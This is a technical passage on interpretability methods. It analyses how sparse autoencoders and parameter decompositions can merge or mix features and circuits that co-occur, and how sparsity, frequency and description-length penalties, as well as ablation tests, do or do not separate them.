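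Now suppose that both features are still always present but their ratio varies between 1/3 and 3. One latent is no longer enough. The data fill a wedge, or cone, with edges along $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. Because activations can't be negative, two latents reconstruct everything exactly if their directions enclose this cone. The axes do, but so do the cone's own edges. Writing an input $(x,y)$ as $a\,(3,1)/\sqrt{10}+b\,(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ gives

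$$a=\tfrac{\sqrt{10}}{8}(3x-y),\qquad b=\tfrac{\sqrt{10}}{8}(3y-x),\qquad a+b=\tfrac{\sqrt{10}}{4}(x+y)\approx0.79\,(x+y).$$

The sparsity penalty is $x+y$ with the axes and 21% lower with the edges, on every input. For $(1,1)$, it is 2 with the axes and 1.58 with the edges. An ordinary encoder can compute $a$ and $b$, since both are linear in the input and non-negative inside the cone.

A sketch shows why the narrowest cone wins. Mark the two directions on a circle of radius 1 and join them with a straight line. Points on that line cost exactly 1. Bringing the directions closer together moves the line outwards, so any input between them costs less. The penalty therefore favours the most extreme ratios in the data, wherever the features themselves may lie. If the ratio varies between $1/r$ and $r$, the learned directions are $(r,1)$ and $(1,r)$:

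| Largest ratio $r$ | Angle between learned direction and feature | Saving compared with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed ratio) | 45° (one merged latent) | 29% |
| 3 | 18° | 21% |
| 10 | 6° | 9% |
| 100 | 0.6° | 1% |

When two features always occur together, a sparse autoencoder can thus tell them apart only if their magnitudes vary enough that each is sometimes nearly absent while the other is strong. A few such inputs probably won't suffice in practice, because a slightly narrower cone of learned directions lowers the sparsity penalty a little on every input and causes reconstruction errors only on those few.

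The result also depends on the L1 penalty and on the number of latents. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations and have no L1 penalty, so every pair of directions that encloses the cone is equally good. If an autoencoder with an L1 penalty has a third latent, placing it along $(1,1)$ lowers the penalty on that input from 1.58 to 1.41. Each further latent inside the cone lowers the penalty a little more, so a wide autoencoder tends to split the cone into many similar latents.

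### Composed features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty would favour common combinations of features, possibly at the expense of rare features. Suppose an autoencoder has three latents for three features, two of which are common and often appear together. It may use one latent for each common feature alone and the third for their combination. This lowers the penalty on many inputs and raises the reconstruction error only on the few that contain the rare feature.

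*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple case with two pairs of features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained exactly one colour and one shape. A small network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. Autoencoders trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of a colour and a shape. When the two magnitudes are equal, this is the fixed-ratio case, and a reader of the post worked out the same sparsity penalties of 2 and $\sqrt2$.

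More surprisingly, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the magnitudes varied independently. The cone argument, which would predict the axes because each feature is often close to zero, does not apply here. The members of a pair point in opposite directions, so the data fill a whole square around the origin instead of a cone. Four latents have to cover every direction, and the best orientation depends on where the activations are largest, which is at the corners. If the magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1 for the axes and $2\sqrt2/3$, or 0.94, for the diagonals. The data contain evidence for the axes, because the two magnitudes are independent along them and not along the diagonals, but the L1 penalty does not measure independence.

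Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More runs found the true features, but some still learned combinations. The penalty can't explain those failures, because on these data it averaged 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. The runs that ended on the diagonals had therefore failed to minimise the loss.

### Nested features and absorption

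An autoencoder, like any dictionary, can add some of a parent feature's direction to its child's and lower the parent's activation to compensate. This lowers the L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described the extreme case, in which the parent's latent does not activate whenever the child is present. Its standard example is a latent for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because the latent for "short" already includes the direction for S.

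They calculated the effect for a parent and child that both have magnitude 1. If the child's latent absorbs a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the average penalty is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta)+p_{\text{parent alone}},$$

which is lowest when $\delta=1$. This calculation lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, so it overstates the saving. With directions of unit length, the cost of an input with both features is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. The conclusion still holds. The number of active latents, by contrast, falls only when absorption is complete.

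In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features whose directions were perpendicular in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one of the rare features appeared only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating on inputs containing both, and the rare feature's latent learned the sum of the two directions. The other two latents stayed correct.

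Absorption was less complete when the parent's magnitude varied. With both features at 1.00, the parent's latent still had an activation of 0.22, which reached zero once the parent's magnitude fell to 0.75. A few examples of the child without the parent also reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. When the parent accompanied the child only 95% of the time, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 on joint inputs, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

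"A is for Absorption" examined Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, for Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure of classification accuracy. On the word "short", it was inactive, and a latent specific to that word was active instead. The second latent's direction had only about a fifth of the first's alignment with the S direction, but its activation was about five times as large. Removing the S direction from the second latent eliminated its effect on the model's spelling. This pattern, called absorption, occurred in every autoencoder the paper tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones.

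### Too few latents

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. With too few, a different error appears, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named hedging. They trained autoencoders with a single latent on two perpendicular features, the first of which was present on 25% of inputs. The result depended on how the second feature was related to it:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned the first feature correctly.
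- When the second appeared only with the first (on 20% of its inputs), the latent also included the second feature, at about a quarter of the strength.
- When the second was present on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without it, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one.
- When those two rates were reversed, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

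Reconstruction error causes this mixing. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on another 10%, both with magnitude 1. A latent that points along the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the second reduces the error to 0.07, because the improvement on inputs with both features outweighs the added error on inputs with only the first.

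A second latent fixed both of the merely correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. This is encouraging for features that sometimes occur apart, but nobody knows how many latents a language model would need. To estimate hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. They then measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, subtracting the movement expected by chance. Hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

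In one case, a new latent for CSS style sheets took part of its direction from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to style sheets. The old latent had apparently included some of the CSS feature because the two features often appeared together.

### Too few active latents

Even an autoencoder with the right number of latents can mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this with BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix the average number of active latents. Their smallest example had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the correct average was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder allowed an average of 2 active latents learned all five features. Another was allowed only 1.8, and training moved it away from the correct solution even though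 it started there. The latents for the other four features each acquired some of the correlated feature, with a negative sign when the correlation was negative.

In a larger example with 50 features, the correct average number of active latents was 11. With an average of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one containing the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their error at a given sparsity, and here they would reject the correct dictionary. Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures of features, but many latents remained correct, whereas none did with 5.

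Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when the limit excludes some active features. Their proof assumes an autoencoder without bias terms, in which every pair of features that the limit affects should mix positively. In the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the trained autoencoders had biases, which can absorb the features' average contribution, so that mixing reduces the error only when features are correlated.

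One proposed diagnostic is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents' directions. In the toy model, this was lowest when an average of 11 latents were active, which was the correct number. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and the latents also worked best as classifiers at about 200. Most public autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents. The measure is better for ruling out values that are much too low than for finding an exact optimum. It also can't be used to detect a pair of features that never separates, because two features merged into one direction can be perpendicular to everything else, and so can both members of a rotated pair.

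### Choosing an autoencoder by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) suggests choosing the autoencoder whose activations take the fewest bits to transmit at a given reconstruction error. As with components of weights, the message contains the index of each active latent and a number for its strength. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active, the message takes at most about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations.

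Among autoencoders with the same error on images of handwritten digits, the one that gave the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. The latents of sparser autoencoders resembled whole digits, and those of denser ones resembled small fragments. The method selects from trained autoencoders, so it needs many training runs and doesn't change what any of them learns.

For co-occurring features, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two codes for features $A$ and $B$ that are simply present or absent. The first has one latent for each. The second has three latents that are never active together: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. Three latents always give fewer active latents per input, so a pure sparsity criterion prefers the composed version. The description lengths are

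$$H(p_A)+H(p_B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(p_A-p_{AB})+H(p_B-p_{AB})+H(p_{AB}),$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are present and $H(p)$ is the average number of bits needed to say whether an event of probability $p$ has happened. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs and they are independent, the two codes take 0.938 and 0.954 bits, so separate latents win. The composed version wins once the features share more than about a quarter of their inputs.

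If $A$ and $B$ are active on exactly the same inputs, neither occurs alone, so the second code uses only one latent and takes half as many bits as the first. This criterion therefore limits composed latents for weakly related features but merges features that always occur together, as the description length for weights does.

They also propose a tree-shaped code for nested features, which transmits whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is active. If the animal feature is active on 10% of inputs and the bird feature on half of those, this code takes 0.569 bits per input. Separate latents for birds and other animals take 0.573, and ordinary latents for animals and birds take 0.755. Minimising description length therefore favours absorption unless the tree code is used, and even then the correct hierarchy is only 0.004 bits shorter. For two features that always occur together, the tree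 code only restores the tie between separate latents and a single merged one, as a code that uses correlations does for weights.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known remedy for absorption trains nested autoencoders of increasing size. The first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must each larger group that contains them. If the innermost group includes the parent's latent but not the child's, turning off the parent's latent on the child's inputs would damage that group's reconstruction. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on a toy model in which child features always appeared with their parents. The nested autoencoder avoided the absorption that occurred in a standard one.

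*SAEBench* (2025) compares methods on language models by looking for words on which the latent for their first letter fails or only weakens and other latents compensate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka autoencoders substantially reduced absorption, splitting and composition on that benchmark. It also notes that they take more computation and don't guarantee that the same latents reappear in another training run.

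They also make hedging worse, because each inner group is a narrow autoencoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observed that hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the two errors nearly cancelled when the inner reconstruction had a quarter of the outer one's weight. When the children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight balanced the errors for all three. At the best compromise, the parent's latent slightly hedged the most common child and lost a little of its activation to the rarest.

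The Matryoshka autoencoder tested on Gemma-2-2B had five nested groups of between 128 and 32,768 latents. With each group weighted at about 0.75 of the next larger one, it beat both the standard autoencoder and the ordinary Matryoshka version on several measures, including splitting and how well single latents worked as classifiers.

None of this separates two features that always occur together. If an inner group has only one latent available for the pair, it will learn the single direction that reconstructs the pair best. For the data with ratios between 1/3 and 3, spread evenly around the diagonal, that direction is $(1,1)$. If the group has two latents available, the choice between cones is the same as in any other autoencoder.

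### Penalties on the directions

Till proposed penalising the cosine similarity between latents' directions, assuming that the network's features are nearly perpendicular. A commenter tried a version of this on a one-layer language model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 with about the same number of active latents. This suggests that the penalty reduces reconstruction quality only slightly, but it doesn't show that the latents are more accurate.

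Anders and colleagues found that penalising similarity between latents didn't help in their toy model, because the diagonals are just as perpendicular as the axes and so receive the same penalty. Penalising absolute similarities sometimes made matters worse by trapping two latents in the same direction. Each one's absolute similarities to the other three latents then add up to 1, but turning one of the pair towards an unused direction would temporarily raise its total to 2.12.

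The cone is a more favourable test, since its edges $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the true features have a similarity of 0. A strong enough penalty on similarity would exclude the edges. However, a perpendicular pair can turn by up to 18 degrees in either direction from the axes and still enclose the data. If both features have the same average strength $\mu$, turning the pair by an angle $\theta$ makes the average L1 loss $2\mu\cos\theta$, so the axes have the highest loss of any perpendicular pair that fits. Training would favour $(3,1)$ with $(-1,3)$, or the mirror image, which puts one latent on the edge of the cone and the other outside it.

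*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) combines a penalty on the squared inner products of the directions with a TopK autoencoder. With no L1 penalty, every angle in that range would be equally good for this pair of features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead discourages each top-level latent's encoder from responding to another latent's direction. This can reduce redundancy, but the cone's edges already meet this condition, because the encoder for $(3,1)$ computes $3x-y$, which is zero for $(1,3)$. Any two directions that reconstruct the plane exactly have encoders with this property.

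*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a more selective penalty. It trains a second, much smaller dictionary to rebuild the first one's directions from a few shared pieces, and penalises directions that are easy to rebuild this way. This should discourage a latent for "red triangle" if other latents contain red or triangle separately. But if red things were always triangles and triangles always red, no other latent would need to contain one piece without the other, and the merged direction would look like a single piece.

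The usual measurements can also miss merged features. *C²R* (2026) adds a regulariser that encourages consistency across samples, and reports the lowest absorption and composition among the methods it compares, on Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter model. It measures composition by finding each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent and averaging the results. A latent that merges two inseparable features therefore gets a perfect score if it is perpendicular to all the others.

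## Penalties on frequency and other measures of simplicity

A decomposition can also merge two circuits that almost never act together if they share an input or output vector, because their sum then has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency penalty in the 2026 paper to correct this. The penalty separates circuits that the network uses at different times, but it does not favour separating circuits used at the same time.

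### Sixty-four circuits in eight pieces

The cleanest example is a network that Gibson (2025) designed in *Ping pong computation in superposition*. It stores many small circuits and runs exactly one of them on each input, without error. Each layer consists of blocks of neurons, and each circuit passes its data back and forth between its own pair of blocks. At each step, a large negative bias silences every block except the one that should receive the data.

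Eight blocks give 64 ordered pairs, and Bushnaq and colleagues cite a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. Suppose for simplicity that each block is a single neuron and that the rest of the layer carries labels for the two blocks in use. Each circuit then needs one weight for the step from the first block to the second, and the 64 circuits fill an 8 × 8 table of weights.

One decomposition lists the 64 weights separately. The eight weights that leave any one neuron also form a rank-one matrix, since they all multiply that neuron's activation. Merging them gives a piece that sends a value to all eight destinations whenever one of its circuits runs, and the bias keeps the seven wrong destinations inactive. The eight merged pieces add up to the same weights as the 64 separate ones, pass the same removal tests and need one active piece per input. Merging the eight weights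 that arrive at each neuron instead gives a third decomposition with the same score.

The subcomponents with two unrelated uses that Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in language models seemed to switch between them depending on whether the number they read was strongly positive or strongly negative. A small example shows how this can happen. Let a subcomponent read a number $r$ and write $(r,-r)$ to two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. If $r=2$, only the first neuron responds, and if $r=-2$, only the second does. One can split the subcomponent into a piece that writes $(r,0)$ and a piece that writes $(0,-r)$. On any input, the piece whose neuron is silent can be removed, so the number of active pieces stays the same. (If the two signs stand for opposites, such as singular and plural, it is debatable whether this is one mechanism or two.)

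### The penalty and what it separates

For each subcomponent $c$, let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g|^p$ over all positions in a training batch, where $g$ is its causal importance. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is simply the number of positions where the subcomponent is active. The importance and frequency losses together add

$$s_c+\beta\,s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\qquad\beta=0.5,$$

for each subcomponent, divided by the number of positions. Without the second term, every use of a subcomponent would cost 1. With it, each use costs more the more often the subcomponent is active. A use costs about 5.98 for a subcomponent that is active 1,000 times and 5.48 for one that is active 500 times.

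The table shows what this means for two circuits that could share one rank-one piece. Together they are active on 1,000 inputs.

| Decomposition | Cost |
|---|---|
| One merged piece, active 1,000 times | 5,984 |
| Two pieces active 500 times each, never together | 5,484 |
| Two pieces active 540 times each, 80 of them together | 5,983 |
| Two pieces active 1,000 times each, always together | 11,967 |

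Separating the circuits lowers the penalty by 500 if they are never active on the same input. This reduction disappears once they share about 80 inputs, because each shared input requires two active pieces instead of one. If the circuits are always active together, separating them doubles the penalty.

When the circuits never overlap but one is more common, separating them lowers the penalty by about $\beta s H(q)$, where $q$ is the first circuit's share of the $s$ uses and $H(q)$ is again the number of bits needed to say which circuit is in use. If one circuit accounts for a tenth of the uses, the reduction is about 234, compared with 500 when both are equally common. In the network with 64 circuits, if each circuit is active on 1,000 inputs, the total penalty is about 479,000 for the eight merged pieces and 383,000 for the separate ones.

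Increasing $\beta$ hardly changes the result for overlapping circuits. Even with the frequency term alone, the gain from separating the two halves would vanish at about 95 shared inputs. A steeper function would keep the circuits separate at greater overlap, and a penalty of $s_c^2$ would do so until they shared about 414 of their 1,000 inputs. But no positive function of frequency can give two pieces that are active on the same inputs a lower penalty than one piece that is active on those inputs. If the sum of the two circuits has rank two, they can't merge into one subcomponent, but mixing them leaves both frequencies, and therefore the penalty, unchanged.

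The penalty also favours merging nested circuits. Suppose a parent circuit is active on 1,000 inputs and its child on 600 of those, and their sum has rank one. The merged piece has a penalty of 5,984, the same as the parent alone, while listing the child separately adds 3,369.

The pieces must sum to the original weights, so the penalty can split a mechanism into one copy for half the inputs and another for the rest only if something in the network distinguishes the two sets, such as the direction of the activations or a neuron that responds to only one set.

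### Rare circuits and small batches

The count $s_c$ covers one batch, not the whole dataset. The main decomposition used batches of 64 texts with 512 positions each, or 32,768 positions. Two circuits that each appear about once in ten batches will seldom appear in the same one. In most batches that contain either circuit, the merged piece is active once, as a separate piece would be. Separating the two circuits therefore lowers the penalty by only about 0.03 per use, compared with 0.5 for common circuits. As a result, polysemantic pieces built from very rare circuits could remain after training even though their circuits never overlap.

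Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with a frequency coefficient about half the importance coefficient, and warn that too low a value tends to produce fewer, overly polysemantic subcomponents. Raising the frequency coefficient discourages activity in general, so it may require lowering the importance coefficient.

### Why frequently used parts should take more bits

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the form of the penalty largely by experiment, but they also give an argument from description length. A computer stores weights with limited precision. Rounding errors in a frequently used part affect more inputs, so that part needs more bits to keep the total error small.

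Suppose each number in a subcomponent has $b$ bits. The rounding error is then about $a_12^{-b}$ for some constant $a_1$. If a small error $\delta$ changes the output by $a_2\delta^n$ on each input where the subcomponent is active, and the total change must stay below $\varepsilon$, then

$$s\,a_2\,(a_12^{-b})^n<\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b>\frac1n\log_2 s+\text{constant}.$$

With $n=2$, which is typical near a minimum, doubling the number of uses requires half a bit more precision. Multiplying the number of bits by the number of uses gives a term proportional to $s\log_2s$, which is the form of the penalty.

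The argument assumes that errors in an inactive subcomponent have no effect, and that errors in an active one do about the same damage regardless of the subcomponent or input. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Inactive subcomponents often contribute a little interference, and a small error in one active subcomponent may change the output much more than the same error in another.

The step from $\log_2 s$ to $s\log_2 s$ is more questionable, because it counts a part's precision again on every input that uses the part. If a receiver got the whole list of parts once, the precision would count only once per part. One part with 1,000 uses would then need bits in proportion to $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$, while two parts with 500 uses each would need bits in proportion to $2\log_2 500 \approx 18$, so the same precision argument would favour merging the two. The frequency penalty therefore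 depends on describing each input to a receiver who has no list of parts, which is also how the rank term in the clustering cost is justified.

### Rank depends on the layers

Rank did not distinguish one circuit from eight in Gibson's network. It can also differ for the same computation, depending on which layers perform it. Suppose a mechanism uses two neurons that read the same number and write in the same direction. If both are in one layer, the mechanism occupies a rank-one piece of the input matrix and a rank-one piece of the output matrix, for a total rank of two. If they are in consecutive layers, and the second can still read the original number, the mechanism occupies a rank-one piece of each of four matrices, for a total rank of four, even though the network may compute exactly the same function.

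Braun and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2025 and reported a possible symptom. They hand-built a network to approximate four trigonometric functions, using ten neurons for each function, usually spread over several layers. In the run they chose to show, attribution-based decomposition mostly assigned one function to each component, but some components lost their output weights in one layer to other components. The simplicity penalty may have discouraged components from keeping only a few weights in a layer. However, the method was very sensitive to its settings on this network, so the example is weak evidence for that explanation.

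### The local learning coefficient

As a possible replacement for rank, Braun and colleagues suggested some version of the weight-refined local learning coefficient. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by varying the weights of one part of a network while holding the others fixed. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

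$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)},$$

the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated error halves. If the loss rises as $w^2$, halving the tolerance shrinks the allowed range by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If it rises as $w^4$, the coefficient is only $1/4$.

The learning coefficient makes the precision argument for the frequency penalty more general. In that argument, using a part twice as often halves the error it may make on each input. The exponent $1/n$ is the learning coefficient of a single weight whose errors grow as $\delta^n$, so the penalty in effect assumes that every part has the same coefficient. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a whole model with learning coefficient $\lambda$. For $N$ data points, some two-part code has an excess length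 of $\lambda\log N$, apart from smaller terms. This code describes the model only once, which supports counting precision once instead of at every use.

The coefficient $\lambda$ may not depend on how a mechanism is arranged. Suppose two weights in different layers affect the output only through their sum. If they change by $w_1$ and $w_2$ from their trained values, the loss near those values rises as $(w_1+w_2)^2$. Then $\lambda=1/2$, the same as for a single weight, even though a count based on rank would be two.

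A penalty on the coefficient $\lambda$ does not favour separating two independent mechanisms that always act together. If the loss rises as $w_1^2+w_2^2$, each mechanism has a coefficient of $1/2$ and the pair has a coefficient of 1, so merging them leaves the total unchanged. Unlike rank, the coefficient of a pair can exceed the sum of the two mechanisms' coefficients. If the loss rises as $w_1^2w_2^2$, changing either weight alone does not raise it, so each mechanism has a coefficient of 0, but the pair has a coefficient of $1/2$. The penalty could therefore separate a mechanism from its backup, even though neither can be understood without the other.

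Experiments give some support for the coefficient as a measure of complexity. In small two-layer transformers, Wang and colleagues found that attention heads with low values tended to run simple algorithms, such as matching brackets, while those with high values had memorised many common word sequences. Two induction heads had almost identical values, but the values differed when the researchers measured them on computer code alone. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found that models with higher estimated coefficients were harder to compress.

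This measure of simplicity would be difficult to use in a decomposition. Wang and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly perturbing the weights at random, and they trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. They also apply it to parts of the network that are separate sets of weights, such as attention heads, whereas subcomponents of one matrix overlap in the same entries. A penalty on subcomponents would need a new definition of the measure and a way to estimate it with much less computation.

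### Other definitions of a simple part

Some recent alternatives would treat two jointly active mechanisms differently because they don't rely only on when the parts are active. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) divides weight matrices into units that read from and write to few places. One version uses only the weights and no data, so its decomposition doesn't depend on whether two mechanisms ever act separately.

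The $2\times2$ identity matrix shows why this can help. The pieces along the axes have four connections (nonzero entries in their input and output vectors), while the rotated pieces have eight. Counting connections therefore selects the pieces along the axes, which penalties on the size of the pieces can't do. But the choice depends on the coordinates and need not be unique. The engineer's matrix from the discussion of jointly active blocks has three nonzero entries. The engineer's own pieces, its columns, have five connections in total, and so do its rows, so counting connections narrows infinitely many splits to these two but can't choose between them.

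Cao and colleagues also describe an ideal objective that could break the tie by penalising the effect of each weight component on each activation feature. If the two outputs of the identity matrix are separate features, then for input $(3,1)$ the axis pieces change them by a total of 4 and the rotated pieces by a total of 6. However, the features must be separated first, which may be impossible if they always occur together. The objective also takes too much computation, because with 36,864 components and as many features, as in their larger experiments, there are about 1.4 billion pairs to test. The method they use instead takes less computation but still lets components like the two axis pieces mix.

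Two proposals from 2025 don't help with such pairs. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* discusses, finds directions in weight space by reconstructing each input's gradient from a few of them. This is dictionary learning with gradients as the data, so two directions that are always active together can be mixed, just as two dictionary vectors can. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) trains networks to minimise the two-part description length. This may produce simpler networks, but it counts bits for the whole network, so the count doesn't depend on how the network is divided.

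### Short descriptions of computations

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) write that "we lack a principled, general-purpose measure" of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. They see the rank constraint and the frequency penalty as two possible substitutes, and have no reason to think these are optimal. Both apply to the weights in use rather than to the computation those weights perform.

This difference matters for mechanisms that always act together. Suppose one mechanism takes a number $x$ as input, another takes a number $y$, and each number has ten possible values. If the output is $f(x)+h(y)$, two tables with ten entries each describe it completely, while a single table for the pair would need 100 entries. Describing the mechanisms separately is therefore shorter, even if both are active on every input. If the two numbers interact in the same neurons, the large table may be unavoidable,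 and it makes sense to treat the mechanisms as one.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure such interactions. They scored pairs of subcomponents that feed the same layer of neurons by multiplying the overlap in the neurons the two write to by the overlap in when the two are strongly active. They scaled the scores so that each subcomponent gets 1 when paired with itself. In the model's first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the larger scores came from pairs that the clustering had put in the same component or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything.

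For a jointly active pair, the activity overlap can be large however the pair is split, so the score depends mainly on which neurons the pieces write to. If the identity matrix feeds two neurons, the axis pieces write to different neurons and don't interact, while the rotated pieces write equally to both. A penalty on this score would therefore favour the axis pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues used the score only to examine a finished decomposition, and they call it crude because it doesn't measure how much an interaction affects the network's output.

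## What ablation tests and new data can separate

Penalties on sparsity, frequency or size depend on when parts are active and on their weights. Ablation tests also use the network's outputs when its weights are changed. This evidence rules out many false decompositions, but the standard test gives little information about how to divide two parts that are always active together.

### The strict removal condition

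Let $P_c$ be the weights of part $c$ and $g_c$ its causal importance on input $x$. In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues require that for every choice of numbers $r_c$ between 0 and 1,

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_c m_cP_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta),\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights. Active parts stay whole and inactive ones can shrink or vanish, so every set of parts that contains all the active ones must reproduce the output.

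In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues explain why they need such a strict condition by describing a decomposition that is really a lookup table. It has one invented component for each input in the data, chosen only to give the right output on that input, and a last component that makes the components sum to the original weights.

Suppose the network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3. With 1,000 inputs, the table has 1,000 components equal to 3 and a last one equal to −2,997. Each input needs only its own component, so the table is as sparse as the correct decomposition, which has a single component of 3. The table's combined penalty for importance and frequency is also lower, at 1,500 compared with 5,984, because each invented component is active only once. But the table fails the removal test, because keeping an input's own component and another component of 3 makes the network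 multiply by 6.

The expert networks that Braun and colleagues describe fail for the same reason. They could pass only if all the experts, and the component that balances them, counted as active on every input, but then the decomposition would not be sparse.

The condition also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one prompt and a second set explains the output on another, their union contains both sets, so it must reproduce both outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from explaining single prompts to explaining whole behaviours in this way.

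Removing inactive components can also reveal that a component mixes functions for different inputs. Braun and colleagues removed half the components of their compressed-computation network at random, sparing those for the inputs that were present. This usually changed the output little, but the error was much larger on some inputs because some components also contained part of a second input's function. The error appears when the second input is present and the first is not. If the two inputs always occurred together, the mixed component would always be spared when the network needed it, so the test would not detect the mixing.

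If two parts are always active together, every removal test keeps both whole on the inputs where they are active, so any other two parts with the same sum do equally well there. Tests can favour one split over another only on inputs where both parts are inactive, and only if the parts still read something from the activations on those inputs.

### Searching for the worst removal

Training with random removal worked well enough on toy networks. On language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that this training alone left combinations of inactive parts whose removal did much more damage than a typical random removal.

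A rough calculation shows how much more selective ablation can change than random ablation. The decomposed language model uses 9,972 subcomponents, about 9,767 of them inactive at a typical position. Suppose each inactive subcomponent pushes the same number in the network up or down by 1 at random. Multiplying each by its own random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the total by about 57, but removing only those that push upwards shifts it by about 4,900.

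The search in adversarial parameter decomposition adjusts the numbers $r_c$ step by step in whichever direction increases the error, while the decomposition is trained to reduce it. To evaluate the finished decomposition, the researchers started new searches and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the model with parts removed, which is zero if both assign the same probabilities to the next token.

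| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps the altered model does worse than uniform guessing, even though the search has changed only parts that are supposed to be removable. Random removal raises the prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84.

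However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal. In theoretical models of superposition, a network holds more circuits than neurons, and each inactive circuit contributes a little noise. The noise mostly cancels, but an unlimited search could remove the circuits with negative noise and keep those with positive noise, as in the calculation above. A decomposition into exactly the right circuits would then fail the test unless it counted many unused circuits as active.

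Their evaluation requires the search to use the same removals on every text in a batch of 128, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs and can't exploit the noise on a single one. They leave open how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals a researcher would realistically perform.

The search can change only inactive parts, so running it longer doesn't test a jointly active pair any better on inputs where both parts are active. A longer search could help on inputs where the pair is inactive, but the small readings there may be hard to distinguish from the noise that a good decomposition should be allowed to ignore.

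Testing rank-one pieces separately is stricter than testing the component they form, and can even create a jointly active pair. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output on some input. The merged component adds nothing at any strength, so it counts as inactive. Tested separately, the pieces can shift the output by up to 5 in either direction, so both count as active even though the component isn't needed on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

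### Removing a part that is in use

Removing one part of a jointly active pair while the network is using both can reveal more about the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for two subcomponents in different layers that help the language model close an angled bracket. The original model gave the right token a probability of 0.547. This fell to 0.158 without one subcomponent, 0.243 without the other, and 0.046 without either.

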